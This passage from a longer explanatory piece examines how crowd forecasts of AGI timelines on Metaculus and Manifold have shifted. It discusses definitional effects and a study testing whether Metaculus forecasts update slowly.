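Changes in a crowd's forecast are harder to interpret because no single author can explain them. After the swings described earlier, the Metaculus date for AGI was 2038. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold markets that put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50% in December 2025. A change of definition could account for part of this apparent further shortening of eight years, because the earlier dates came from Metaculus alone and the aggregate combines markets on two sites.

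Changing the definition of AGI can move a forecast more than years of new evidence. The same project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also changed a lot, with no new evidence about AI, depending on whether respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year at which it reached a given probability.

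If a crowd updates too slowly, its forecast should have momentum, so that a rise today makes a rise tomorrow more likely. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected this after he noticed a Metaculus forecast that had fallen almost every day. He suggested that if early visitors predict 80% and the news then justifies 10%, the displayed number may fall only gradually as new people add their predictions to the old ones.

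*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tested for momentum on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, using the median forecast that the site shows the public. Overall, a forecast that had risen one day tended to fall slightly the next, probably because a few careless predictions can move the median on a question that has few predictions. Only the questions with the most predictions had any momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next. At that correlation, a rise of 2 points today predicts a further rise of 0.2 points tomorrow. Over two days, the effect disappeared.

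So Metaculus doesn't seem to take weeks to respond to ordinary news, and on small questions its forecasts move slightly too much. Even a correct forecast can fall day after day while nothing happens, so Alexander's example alone isn't evidence of slow updating.

The study provides much less evidence about AGI forecasts. It covered yes-or-no questions, but the best-known AGI forecasts are dates. It also looked for momentum from one day to the next, but slow updating about AGI would happen over years. Suppose a crowd should have raised its probability by 15 points at once but spread the rise evenly over a year, at about 0.04 points a day. If ordinary daily noise is half a point, the drift would produce a correlation of less than 0.01 between one day's change and the next, which is far too small for this method to detect.

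Comparing old forecasts with what happened, as Todd did, is a better way to detect that kind of delay. But the forecasts he used all cover the same 18 months, and one unexpectedly fast stretch of progress could have made nearly every forecaster look slow.
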